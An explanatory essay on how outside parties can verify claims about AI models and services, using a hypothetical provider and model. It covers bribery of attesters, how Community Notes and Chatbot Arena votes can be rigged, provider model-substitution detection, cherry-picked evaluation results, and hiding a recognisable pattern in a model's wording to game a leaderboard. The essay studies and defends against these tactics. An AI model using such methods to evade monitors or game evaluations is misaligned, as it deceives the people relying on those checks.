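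The attack assumes that attesters care only about these payments. Buterin points out that Bitcoin mining has the same weakness and has survived, perhaps because enough participants are altruistic. Organisations that sign under their own names also have reputations to lose. The forum post *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* mentions a similar protection, paying attesters in a token that should lose value if the public learns that a vote was corrupt. A more direct fix would be to pay attesters for accuracy, as measured by someone outside the vote, instead of for agreement.

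Ordinary bribes can work in any network. A briber wants proof that the attester did as agreed, and a signed attestation provides it. Soóki-Tóth and Seres (2025) study blockchain contracts that can exchange the bribe for such proof automatically, so neither side has to trust the other. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) distinguishes bribes for following instructions from bribes paid only if the attack succeeds. A bribe that depends on success gives each bribed attester a reason to recruit others.

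Adding attesters doesn't necessarily make bribery more expensive. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, argues that bribing a majority of a blockchain's miners can cost less than an earlier analysis suggested. A small miner knows that joining the attack will barely change its chance of success and that most of the damage will fall on others, so a small bribe may be enough.

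Bribery is harder if any one attester can stop an attack by raising an alarm, because the briber has to silence all of them. *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains* (2026) analyses networks in which watchers pay a penalty for failing to report an attack. With n watchers, bribery is unprofitable if the attacker would gain less than about n times the penalty, and profitable above about n(n − 1) times the penalty. For ten watchers and a penalty of $10,000, those limits are roughly $100,000 and $900,000. A favourable test result could be worth far more than that to a large AI company. The alarm also has to come with evidence that others can check, or a single dishonest watcher could block every true claim.

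### Copying instead of checking

An attester may also confirm a false claim to avoid the work of checking it. Suppose a network pays $1,000 for each verdict that later proves right, and 95% of the claims it receives are true. An attester who confirms everything without looking earns $950 per claim on average. One who checks properly earns $1,000 minus the cost of checking, so checking pays only if it costs less than $50. Blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. The problem gets worse as claims become more reliable, because blind confirmation is then right more often.

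A network can fine attesters for confirming false claims, but the fine may have to be very large. Suppose a proper check costs $5,000, 5% of claims are false, and the network re-examines 20% of verdicts. An attester who confirms every claim without checking gets caught on only 1% of them, so the fine has to exceed $500,000 to make checking worthwhile. The network could lower the fine by planting claims it knows to be false. If a quarter of all claims were planted, a fine of just over $20,000 would be enough, though attesters would spend a quarter of their effort checking planted claims.

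Slashing means taking an attester's deposit as a fine. If a majority vote decides who was wrong, slashing can punish attesters who were right. For example, if four attesters report 12% and an honest fifth correctly reports 40%, the fifth would lose its deposit. A group that controls the majority would never lose its own deposits. Buterin (2015) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* that many consensus systems resist attackers only up to a certain size, and that an attacker large enough to succeed may pay nothing.

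Commit-then-reveal voting prevents attesters from copying published verdicts. Each attester first publishes a hash of its verdict combined with a secret random number. Once all the hashes are in, everyone reveals their verdict and number, and anyone can check that these match the hash. Without the random number, others could hash each of the few possible verdicts and see which one matched. The procedure can't stop attesters from sharing verdicts privately or confirming everything without checking.

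Random assignment makes it harder for Calder to pick friendly attesters. Suppose 6 out of 30 attesters are colluding with Calder and a panel of five will decide. If Calder chooses the panel, it can pick only colluders. If the network draws the panel at random, colluders get a majority only 4.1% of the time, though this rises to 50% with 15 colluders. Calder could also try to bribe the panel after the draw, unless the network keeps the panel's members secret until they have voted. Random assignment doesn't protect against a mistake that all 30 attesters share.

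In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose a network for auditing AI models' reasoning that combines several of these measures. It assigns auditors to pieces of the reasoning, collects their votes by commit-then-reveal, weights the votes by stake and slashes the stakes of auditors who do badly. They prove that, under their model's assumptions, the network's verdicts are correct even if up to 30% of participants are dishonest. In tests, it did better than the methods they compared it with, but was right only 72.4% of the time.

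### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes paid checkers honest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants that could pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports. Despite these safeguards, regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000. Some auditors were probably skipping some measurements, which is an example of the verifier's dilemma.

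*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants, run with the regulator. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within two weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

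Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely put a plant below the legal limit, often only just below it. Under the new one, such false readings were 80% less common. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully in the new one, so the difference wasn't only due to which auditors took part. The plants also polluted less in response, and the dirtiest ones cut their emissions most. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, reports an overall reduction of 28%. In 2015 Gujarat introduced statewide software that assigns auditors at random.

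Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy pay in the second year had an effect of its own. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, for example, a plant could easily undermine higher pay with a bribe.

The reform gave each plant one auditor and had a different kind of institution repeat some of the work, without any voting. An AI network could probably gain more from changing who chooses and pays its attesters than from adding more of them, especially since AI companies often choose their own evaluators. But Gujarat had advantages that would be hard to reproduce. Its regulator could require plants to accept an auditor and shut down plants that failed to report. Pollution is also fairly easy to measure twice, whereas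 two competent groups may disagree about how to test a model.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Another approach is to give more weight to agreement between attesters who are unlikely to share a bias. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, does this. Users write short notes on misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Until March 2022, when X was still called Twitter, a simple majority decided which notes to display (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). The platform now requires support from people with different points of view.

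Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the core calculation. An algorithm uses past ratings to place raters on a scale, so that people who tend to agree are close together. The scale usually corresponds to political orientation. The algorithm predicts each rating as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

with 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is the rater's general generosity, f_u is the rater's position on the scale and f_n is the note's slant. What remains is i_n, the note's helpfulness after allowing for everything else. The algorithm chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, and a note has to have an i_n above about 0.40 to appear.

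For a single note, this amounts to plotting the ratings against the raters' positions and drawing a straight line through them. Suppose 90 people at position 0.5 rate a note helpful and 10 people at −0.5 rate it not helpful. The note has 90% support. But the line rises from 0 at −0.5 to 1 at 0.5, so its height in the middle is only 0.5. Subtracting a typical baseline of 0.17 gives an i_n of 0.33, and the note doesn't appear. If five of the ten opponents had found it helpful, the middle of the line would be at 0.75 and i_n would be 0.58, enough to pass. (The real algorithm also pulls all these values slightly towards zero.)

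An AI network could similarly look for claims that both Calder's usual supporters and its usual critics confirm. This would reduce the effect of loyalty or hostility to the company, but not the effect of mistakes that both sides share. X uses only one scale, so if people at both ends believe the same false news report, their agreement looks like strong evidence. Supporters and critics of Calder who used the same faulty testing software would likewise appear to have reached a genuine consensus.

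Attackers can also fake this kind of diversity. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, simulated an attack using real ratings. The attacker's accounts first rate existing notes the way people with various political views would. After rating 100 notes each, 100 simulated accounts ended up spread across most of the scale. The accounts then all rate a target note as helpful, which looks like agreement across the political spectrum. Fewer than ten such ratings could push 7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold, or 10.7% if the accounts could reach the ends of the scale. Each account needs a phone number, which costs about $3 a month, so an attack with ten accounts would cost around $30.

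Fitting a straight line also means that a negative rating can improve a note's score. If everyone who has rated a note is near −0.5 and likes it, a single "not helpful" rating from an account at −1 makes the line steeper and raises its height in the middle.

To counter these attacks, X now calculates a second score using only ratings it requested from users, and blocks a note if the two scores differ too much. If X asked a random 1% of users about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. Selvam and colleagues studied only the core algorithm, and X has other safeguards, including searches for accounts that often rate together. These safeguards should make it harder to reuse the same accounts, so the $30 estimate applies better to a single attack than to a series of attacks.

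Raters can also block good notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings. When about 20% of raters marked down every helpful note with a particular slant, none of those notes appeared, while notes with the opposite slant were unaffected. In some simulations with biased or polarised raters, 5% of raters were enough to block nine out of ten targeted notes. The algorithm ignores raters who often disagree with its final decisions but, as with slashing by majority vote, a large enough group can avoid the penalty by changing those decisions.

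Requiring agreement across viewpoints also leaves most notes undecided. Of the 1.85 million notes in Selvam and colleagues' data, which run to January 2025, 7.9% counted as helpful and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours before a note appears, by which time most people who will see the post have already seen it. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that since late 2025 X has used a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. The paper also says that nobody has formally worked out what this type of algorithm guarantees. A simple threshold rule has a known limit on how many dishonest attesters it can tolerate, but designers of a network modelled on Community Notes would have to find their network's limit by testing.

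## Vouching for model outputs

Vouching for the clinic's one-page summary involves three separate claims: that the text came from Wren, that Calder's service runs the model it advertises rather than a cheaper one, and that the summary is right about the patient.

Each claim needs a different attester. Someone can vouch for the origin of a text only if they recorded the exchange or can show that the model would have written that text. A checker can vouch for the service by sending it test questions, without seeing the clinic's summary, but needs something to compare the answers with, usually a copy of the model. A clinician with the patient's notes can vouch for the content without knowing anything about models.

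### Why a second run differs

Rebuilders can check a Debian package by comparing two hashes. This method usually fails for language model outputs, because running the same model twice on the same question often produces different text, even when nobody has tampered with either run.

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and the software picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the token with the highest score, so every run on the same input should give the same output. But *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by the company Thinking Machines in which 1,000 such runs of a large model on one input gave 80 different outputs.

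The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Servers process many requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so an answer can depend on how busy the service is. Different chips and software also change the order. The effects are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two have nearly equal scores, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

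Thinking Machines showed that special software can remove most of this variation on fixed hardware. A checker with the same set-up could then look for an exact match. But most providers use their own mix of chips and software, so checkers have to allow for small differences.

### Checking against a trusted copy

Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, removes the element of chance and then measures what is left. The "random" part of each choice comes from a seed, a starting number from which the software computes a fixed series of random-looking numbers. A provider and a checker who use the same seed get the same series. The check then goes as follows:

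1. The customer sends a prompt and a seed, and the provider returns a text.
2. The checker feeds the prompt and the returned text into a trusted copy of the model. Because the text already exists, the copy can process all of it at once, which is much faster than writing it.
3. At each position, the checker adds the noise from the seed to the copy's scores and finds the token it would have picked.
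4. If the provider returned the same token, the position counts as zero. If not, it counts as the gap between the two tokens' totals.
5. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold taken from honest runs.

Using the provider's own text in step 2 keeps the runs aligned, so one different token doesn't spoil the comparison for the rest. The gap at a position is

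(s_c + T × g_c) − (s_p + T × g_p)

where s is a token's score, g is its noise, T is the temperature, and c and p stand for the checker's and the provider's token. Suppose the copy gives "penicillin" a score of 5.0 and "amoxicillin" 4.7, the noise is 0.1 and 0.3, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 5.1 and 5.0, so the checker expects "penicillin". If the provider returned "amoxicillin", the gap is only 0.1, and rounding could explain it. Rounding would very rarely explain a gap of 4. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

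The main test was for quantisation, which is storing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save money. A provider might advertise 16-bit weights but run 4-bit ones. Karvonen and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random batch of tokens from the cheating set-up looks worse than a random honest batch. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models. The stricter columns count only thresholds at which at most 1% of honest batches would be wrongly flagged. The "8-bit memory" columns cover a subtler saving, compressing the model's working memory of the text so far.

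| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights, stricter | 8-bit memory | 8-bit memory, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.9993 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A one-page summary has a few hundred tokens, which is probably enough to reveal 4-bit weights but not the subtler saving. To detect that, a checker would have to pool many answers, and the result would be evidence about Calder's service, not about the clinic's page.

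The checker also has to decide which runs count as honest. One widely used program ran the Qwen model faithfully but differed from the reference about as much as 8-bit memory did. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main honest set, and they acknowledge that users have to judge what variation is acceptable.

In November 2025 they tried the method on five companies that sell access to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They used temperature zero, which needs no seed, and collected about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's looked like the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. But Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference, so the result doesn't prove cheating. A close match isn't conclusive either,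 because a dishonest provider could run the right model for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for all others. Checking ordinary traffic requires the provider to accept seeds and disclose how it picks tokens.

### Fingerprints from inside the model

A provider can also send evidence from the model's internal calculations. TOPLOC (Ong and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer in compact form. A checker that has the model's weights runs the text through its own copy and compares the values. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses small deviations such as quantisation. Their variant, Activation-DiFR, compresses the internal values differently and needed two tokens to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999.

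Such fingerprints show that a text and a set of internal values belong together, but not that the model wrote the text. A Calder employee could write a summary by hand, run it through Wren and send genuine fingerprints. This would save Calder no computing, so fingerprints protect against a provider that wants to cut costs, but not against one that wants to pass off other text as Wren's. Token-DiFR should catch the second kind, since a person's wording would seldom match the tokens that the seed selects.

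### Nodes that judge one another

Gaia, a network in which people run open models on their own computers and sell the answers, aims to check those answers without a trusted copy of the model. Its nodes form groups, some with more than 1,000 members, and the operators in each group promise to run the same model with the same reference documents. *TRUST, BUT VERIFY* (Yuan, Snewin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that validators repeatedly question every node in a group, convert each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and flag nodes whose answers lie far from the others. A flagged node could lose its rewards for several 12-hour rounds, or even its deposit.

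This assumes that most nodes are honest. If two thirds of a group switched to the same cheaper model, the honest third would appear to be the ones cheating.

To test the idea, Yuan and colleagues asked three models 20 factual questions, 25 times each. On average, the distance between two models' answers was 32 to 65 times the scatter within one model's answers. With a single model and two sets of documents, one about Paris and one about London, the ratio ranged from 5 to 26.

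These ratios greatly overstate the separation between the models, because the distance adds up differences across all 1,536 numbers, while the scatter is a typical value for just one. Measured the same way as the distance, the scatter is √1536, or about 39, times larger, and the ratios for the three models fall to between 0.8 and 1.7. Yuan and colleagues had set a target of three times the two models' combined scatter. Validators may still be able to tell the models apart, because averaging repeated answers cancels some of the scatter, but the experiment doesn't show how reliably.

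The experiment also included no cheating or colluding nodes and no compressed copies of the right model, though running a compressed copy would be an obvious way to save money. The largest distance came from the question of who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, which all three models presumably got right, so the method seems to respond to wording more than accuracy. Gaia also still relies on some central decisions, since its governing organisation has to approve each validator and the owner of each group supplies the questions. Because the models are open, validators could run a trusted copy themselves, though this would take more computing.

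### A developer that checks its vendors

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and other companies sell access to them. Karvonen and colleagues cite Moonshot's finding that some vendors were only 61–72% similar to its reference in how the model called tools (outside programs it can ask to use). According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the check sends Moonshot's official prompts to a vendor and compares the resulting tool calls with a baseline recorded from Moonshot's own service.

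A vendor can fail this check by accident. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer recounts trying to match Moonshot's results using vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models. Moonshot's service had made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 responses without a formatting error. The developer used the published weights and had no wish to cheat, but the first attempt was "broken" and took some debugging.

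Moonshot AI seems to treat many failures as bugs. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes working with the developers of such programs to fix problems and letting vendors test new models before release. The company also plans a public leaderboard. That would put pressure on careless vendors, but Moonshot sells access to Kimi too, so it would be grading its competitors against itself. Other parties can repeat most of the tests, which limits unfairness. But vendors can also read the published prompts, so a dishonest one could give them special treatment.

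### Models that outsiders cannot run

Anyone with suitable hardware can rerun an open model, but only a few testers have access to Wren's weights. Those testers could run Token-DiFR for the clinic if Calder told them how it picks tokens and the clinic showed them the patient's notes. Everyone else can only query the service or rely on proofs and secure hardware.

Querying a service reveals little on its own. Statistical tests can compare its answers with a trusted sample, but Wren would have to get that sample from a tester or from answers saved earlier. According to Karvonen and colleagues, one such test can't reliably detect 8-bit compression even with 100 reference answers per prompt. Some cheating leaves no trace in the answers. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *IMMACULATE* that providers charge for reasoning tokens they hide, so customers can't count them.

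IMMACULATE is a system for randomly auditing closed models. Calder would first publish a hash of Wren's weights. It would also send a short code with every answer, committing Calder to the scores it used without revealing them. An auditor poses as a customer and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer. Calder then reruns the request at high precision, forcing the same token choices, and proves how far the original scores were from the precise ones. The auditor sees these distances without seeing the weights.

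Guo and colleagues measured these distances on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama 3 70B, 0.017% of the distances exceeded 0.1 in honest runs, compared with 1.7% when the server used 8-bit arithmetic and 11% when it substituted the 8B model. With a threshold that they estimate would flag fewer than one honest answer in 100,000, a single audit caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of 8-bit answers and at least 42% of answers from substituted models.

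Repetition makes up for the low rate. If Calder cheats on 10% of requests and an audit catches 1% of cheating answers, each audit has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 3,000 audits succeeds is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

To protect honest providers, Guo and colleagues would reject a service only after four of a day's 3,000 audits flagged it. That lowers the chance of rejecting a cheating provider on a given day to about 35%, but one that kept cheating would almost certainly be rejected within a month.

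Keeping the records slowed the service by 1% at most. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer, which is practical for a few thousand audits among billions of requests. The prototype produced its proofs in a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor, so its auditors would still have to trust a chip maker, although Guo and colleagues present the system as working without trusted hardware.

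The system also needs an honest auditor whom Calder can't recognise, and somebody sending 3,000 test questions a day might stand out. The published hash commits Calder to one set of weights but doesn't show that the outside testers examined those weights, so Calder could commit to a weaker model from the start. A tester could rule this out by hashing its own copy and comparing the two hashes.

### Recording what a service said

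Sometimes people only need to establish what a service told its users, for instance if Calder denies that Wren recommended a dangerous dose. Starling Lab's *Witness Servers* (2024) describes a prototype that does this for web pages. When an investigator saves a page, several institutions, such as the Harvard Library Innovation Lab, save it at the same moment on their own equipment. Unlike the witnesses of a transparency log, these servers record the page's content. According to Starling Lab (2022), the record draws on the trust people already place in the institutions.

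Different visitors' copies of a web page often vary in small ways, such as a cookie notice or an advertising banner. In *Analogies for a Decentralized Web of Trust*, Simon compares these differences to conflicting testimony in court and argues that they are useful because they show how the page appeared to each visitor.

AI answers are harder to record in this way because the service generates a new one for each request. Three institutions that asked Wren the same question would probably save three different texts. If all three contained the dangerous dose, they would be strong evidence of how Wren behaves, but they would not establish what answer the clinic received. For that, the institutions would have to save the clinic's own conversation. They could do so if the service gave the conversation a public web address, but a conversation containing a patient's notes could not be made public.

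The clinic could at least have a third party timestamp the summary's hash. This would prove that the text existed by a certain date without revealing it, but somebody would still have to vouch that it came from Wren. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Attributes* combines such timestamps with signed statements from different sources about a file, and keeps conflicting statements so investigators can weigh them.

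### Dividing up the reasoning

Huang and colleagues propose having many auditors check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, to find out whether the answer is right. They illustrate this with a stroke-risk score for a 58-year-old man. Two models reach the correct score of 2, but one of them mixes up his age with his weight and a blood test, skips a rule, and infers high blood pressure from the blood test when the notes state it outright. An auditor who saw only the score would pass both models, even though this model's errors happen to cancel out for this patient and might not for the next.

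In the TRUST framework, software splits a model's reasoning into a graph that runs from the overall goal down to single calculations. Ordinary programs check the calculations, language models check most of the steps, and human experts check the hardest ones. A piece passes if auditors holding about two thirds of the panel's stake approve it.

Huang and colleagues' system needs somebody to verify the experts' credentials and write the planted test questions, although they claim that it works "without relying on any central trusted party". Every auditor also depends on the software that splits the reasoning, because it decides who checks each piece. Huang and colleagues suggest using a single model such as GPT-4 for part of that job. They describe the ledger in one place as permissioned, meaning that somebody controls who can run it, and in another as the public Ethereum blockchain.

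The mathematical guarantee also assumes that auditors make their mistakes independently, which language models don't, and that everyone who runs a model as an auditor is honest. The system counts a vote as "correct" if it agrees with the panel, so it rewards auditors for agreeing with each other.

One of the worked examples is also wrong. Huang and colleagues assume that honest human experts err 30% of the time and that 10% of experts are dishonest, so an expert votes correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If four of five experts have to vote correctly, a piece gets the right verdict with probability

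5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.39

Huang and colleagues give 84.7%, but their formula yields 39%. At that rate, the panel would do worse than one expert chosen at random. A lower threshold would help, but fewer dishonest experts would then be enough to approve a bad piece.

The clinic's problem shows another gap. TRUST shows each auditor only a few pieces of the reasoning to protect trade secrets, and Huang and colleagues accept that errors spanning several pieces may go unnoticed. If Wren never considered the penicillin allergy, there may be no piece about it to check. An auditor would have to read the patient's notes to notice the omission. TRUST could remove the single judge who rules on every answer, but it still needs trusted parties to choose the auditors and divide the work.

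### Approved signers for photographs

C2PA's signed histories for photographs and video vouch only for origin. W3C's *Authentic Web workshop*, a report from the web's main standards body, notes that the newest Pixel phones attach this data to their photographs and that LinkedIn can display it. C2PA maintains a list of certificate authorities it trusts to issue certificates for approved products. One workshop proposal was for browsers to support such lists, ideally with a symbol like the padlock for secure websites. Trustnet, another project at the workshop, instead lets each reader choose whose assessments to see.

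Nikon's experience in 2025 shows the limits of approving signers in advance. That summer, Nikon added the ability to sign photographs under the C2PA standard to its Z6III camera. In September, a photographer showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on a picture taken with a different camera that couldn't sign photographs. This required no stolen key or tampering with the camera. Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued, including those of photographers who had never misused the feature, because nobody could tell their pictures from the fakes by the signature alone.

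## Vouching for evaluation results

Calder's claim that Wren scored 12% on a hacking test should be easier to vouch for than a page of text, because a tester with access to the model can rerun the test. But two honest testers can run what they believe is the same test and get very different numbers.

### Four evaluators and one model

Suppose the test has 100 problems, each of which asks the model to break into a practice computer. Four evaluators run it on Wren:

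| Evaluator | Attempts per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 1 | 9% |
| Testing company | 1 | 12% |
| Government institute | 1 | 14% |
| Security firm | 8 | 31% |

All four results could be correct. Say Wren always solves 6 of the problems, solves another 30 one time in five, and never solves the other 64. With one attempt per problem it will solve 6 + 30 × 0.2 = 12 on average, and luck will often move the score by two or three points. The security firm counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts worked, so its expected score is

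6 + 30 × (1 − 0.8⁸) ≈ 31

Evaluators therefore have to agree on how to run the test as well as which test to run. They need the same version of the model and the same safeguards around it, since a filter that blocks hacking requests lowers the score without making the model less capable. They also need to give the model the same tools, because a model that can run commands and search the web will do better than one that can only write text. The instructions, the number of attempts and the time allowed per attempt also affect the result. Finally, evaluators need the same scoring rule. One might give partial credit for getting halfway into a computer, and another might accept a solution that the model found on a website.

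National AI institutes have had to deal with these details. Their international network began testing models jointly in 2024, starting with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and moved on to AI agents in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute says the network has worked on comparability, including the settings used to generate answers and the criteria used to score them. Singapore's institute has written about how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone.

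According to the AI Security Institute, evaluators should report enough for others to replicate their results, and should look for faults in a test, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short. They should also match the set-up to the purpose, which may be to measure a model's best possible performance or its performance in ordinary use. The four scores for Wren differ mainly in which of these they measure. An attacker will try more than once, so someone worried about attackers should pay most attention to the 31% score.

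### When one success outweighs many failures

If the clinic went with the majority, it would conclude that Wren scores about 12% and dismiss the 31% as an outlier. That would be a sensible way to establish what Wren scores with one attempt per problem. But Calder published the figure as reassurance, which depends on Wren being unable to do serious damage as a hacker, and a majority vote is the wrong way to settle a claim like that.

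Suppose Calder says that Wren cannot break into a simulated hospital network. Ten evaluators try to make it do so. Nine fail, but the tenth succeeds and publishes a complete record. Calder's claim is then false, however many evaluators failed.

Even many failed attempts can be weak evidence of security. If Wren succeeds with probability p on each attempt, n independent attempts will all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3% and n = 100, that probability is about 4.8%, so 100 failures barely rule out a success rate of 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also assumes that the attacker is no more skilled than the evaluators. If all nine evaluators used the same poor instructions, their failures may be better evidence about the instructions than about Wren.

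An evaluator could also report a success by mistake, or a competitor of Calder's could invent one. The record has to include the model's hash, the settings, the full transcript and the state of the network beforehand, so that other attesters can check that nobody helped the model, that its instructions didn't contain the solution and that the network had no accidental hole. They can often replay the attack too. A threshold rule makes sense here because the attesters are voting on whether the record is genuine. Checking a record usually takes much less skill than finding an attack, so more parties can take part.

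### Logging a test before running it

Calder can mislead people even if every result it publishes is correct. If it runs the test ten times with one attempt per problem, the lowest of the ten scores will typically be about 9%. Calder could publish that one and delete the rest. Its signature would be valid, and so would an attestation from a trusted execution environment. A transparency log of published results would not help, because it would not include the other nine.

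The log can expose this if Calder has to use it before each run:

1. Calder writes down the model's hash, the version of the test, the tools, instructions, number of attempts, scoring rule and a deadline for reporting.
2. It puts a hash of the plan in the log, as in commit-then-reveal voting.
3. It runs the test.
4. It adds the result to the log, whether good or bad, and reveals the plan.

If Calder logs ten plans but reports only one result, readers will see that nine results are missing. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for the same reason.

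Calder could still run the test privately and log a plan only once it likes the result. An outside evaluator can prevent this by keeping the questions secret until the plan is in the log. It is harder to stop Calder from testing many slightly different versions of Wren, each with its own hash, and releasing the one that did best. The evaluator would have to publish how many versions it received.

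*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote, before releasing Llama 4. The site let some companies test privately and publish only the scores they chose. Even if all 27 versions had been equally good, luck alone would have made the highest score about two standard deviations too high. A public entry for each version, made before voting began, would have let readers allow for this.

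### Rigging a public vote

Chatbot Arena shows each visitor two answers to the same question, and the visitor votes for the better one. The site hides the models' names to keep visitors from voting for a favourite. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker could identify which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time. In an offline simulation of the site, an attacker who could do this needed roughly a thousand votes to change the ranking.

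Chatbot Arena has over 190 models, and a given model appears in only about 1% of comparisons, so an attacker who waits for a target model to appear wastes a lot of time. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a quicker way in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. The site calculates all the ratings together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank, for instance by pulling a close rival below it. In tests on about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred votes rigged this way could improve a model's rank.

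The site already limited how fast people could vote, blocked bots and looked for suspicious users. After working with Huang, Nasr and colleagues, its developers began adding logins and a test to tell people from bots. Like other Sybil defences, these measures make each fake vote harder to cast. They don't stop a company's employees from recognising their own model and voting for it, and the company could make the model easier to recognise by hiding a pattern in its wording.

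### Testing inside sealed hardware

A small group of named evaluators avoids the problem of fake votes, but they need access to the model. Calder doesn't want to hand over the weights, and an evaluator doesn't want to hand over its questions, because Calder could train Wren on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test in a trusted execution environment, so that neither side sees what the other has supplied:

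1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The environment starts from published software, creates an encryption key and signs a statement of what it is running. Calder and the auditor check this statement.
3. Calder encrypts the weights so that only this environment can read them. The auditor does the same with the program and the questions.
4. The environment runs the test and releases one overall score. It signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, program and questions, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.
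5. When the clinic later uses Wren, another such environment loads the model and stops if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the log. Every answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the model, the clinic's prompt and the audit score.

The last step would let the clinic confirm that it is using the model the auditor tested, which an ordinary published score can't show.

The prototype used Amazon's secure hardware and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model compressed to 4 bits. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three tests and compared the results with the same compressed model on an ordinary processor and the uncompressed model on a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models:

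| | Secure processor | Ordinary processor | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The paper's figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for the ordinary processor. By the prices in the table, the secure version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected secure GPUs to bring this down to about five times. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of only a few percent on newer chips, which suggests that the cost could fall further.

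The loss of accuracy is more worrying. The knowledge score was 7.5 points lower than on the GPU, partly because of the compression and partly because the model could handle less text at once. On a hacking test, a loss like this would make Wren look safer than it is. The design lets Calder prove that a compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two are equally capable.

Everyone also has to trust the maker of the hardware, which was Amazon in the prototype. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that relying parties can choose which to believe. But each environment would then hold a copy of the secret weights and questions. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each of three makers' hardware, independently. Someone who insists on all three attestations will be fooled only if the attacker breaks all three, a chance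 of about 1 in 8,000. But the attacker has a 14% chance of breaking at least one and leaking the weights or the questions. Calder may therefore object to using several makers, even though it would make the audit more believable.

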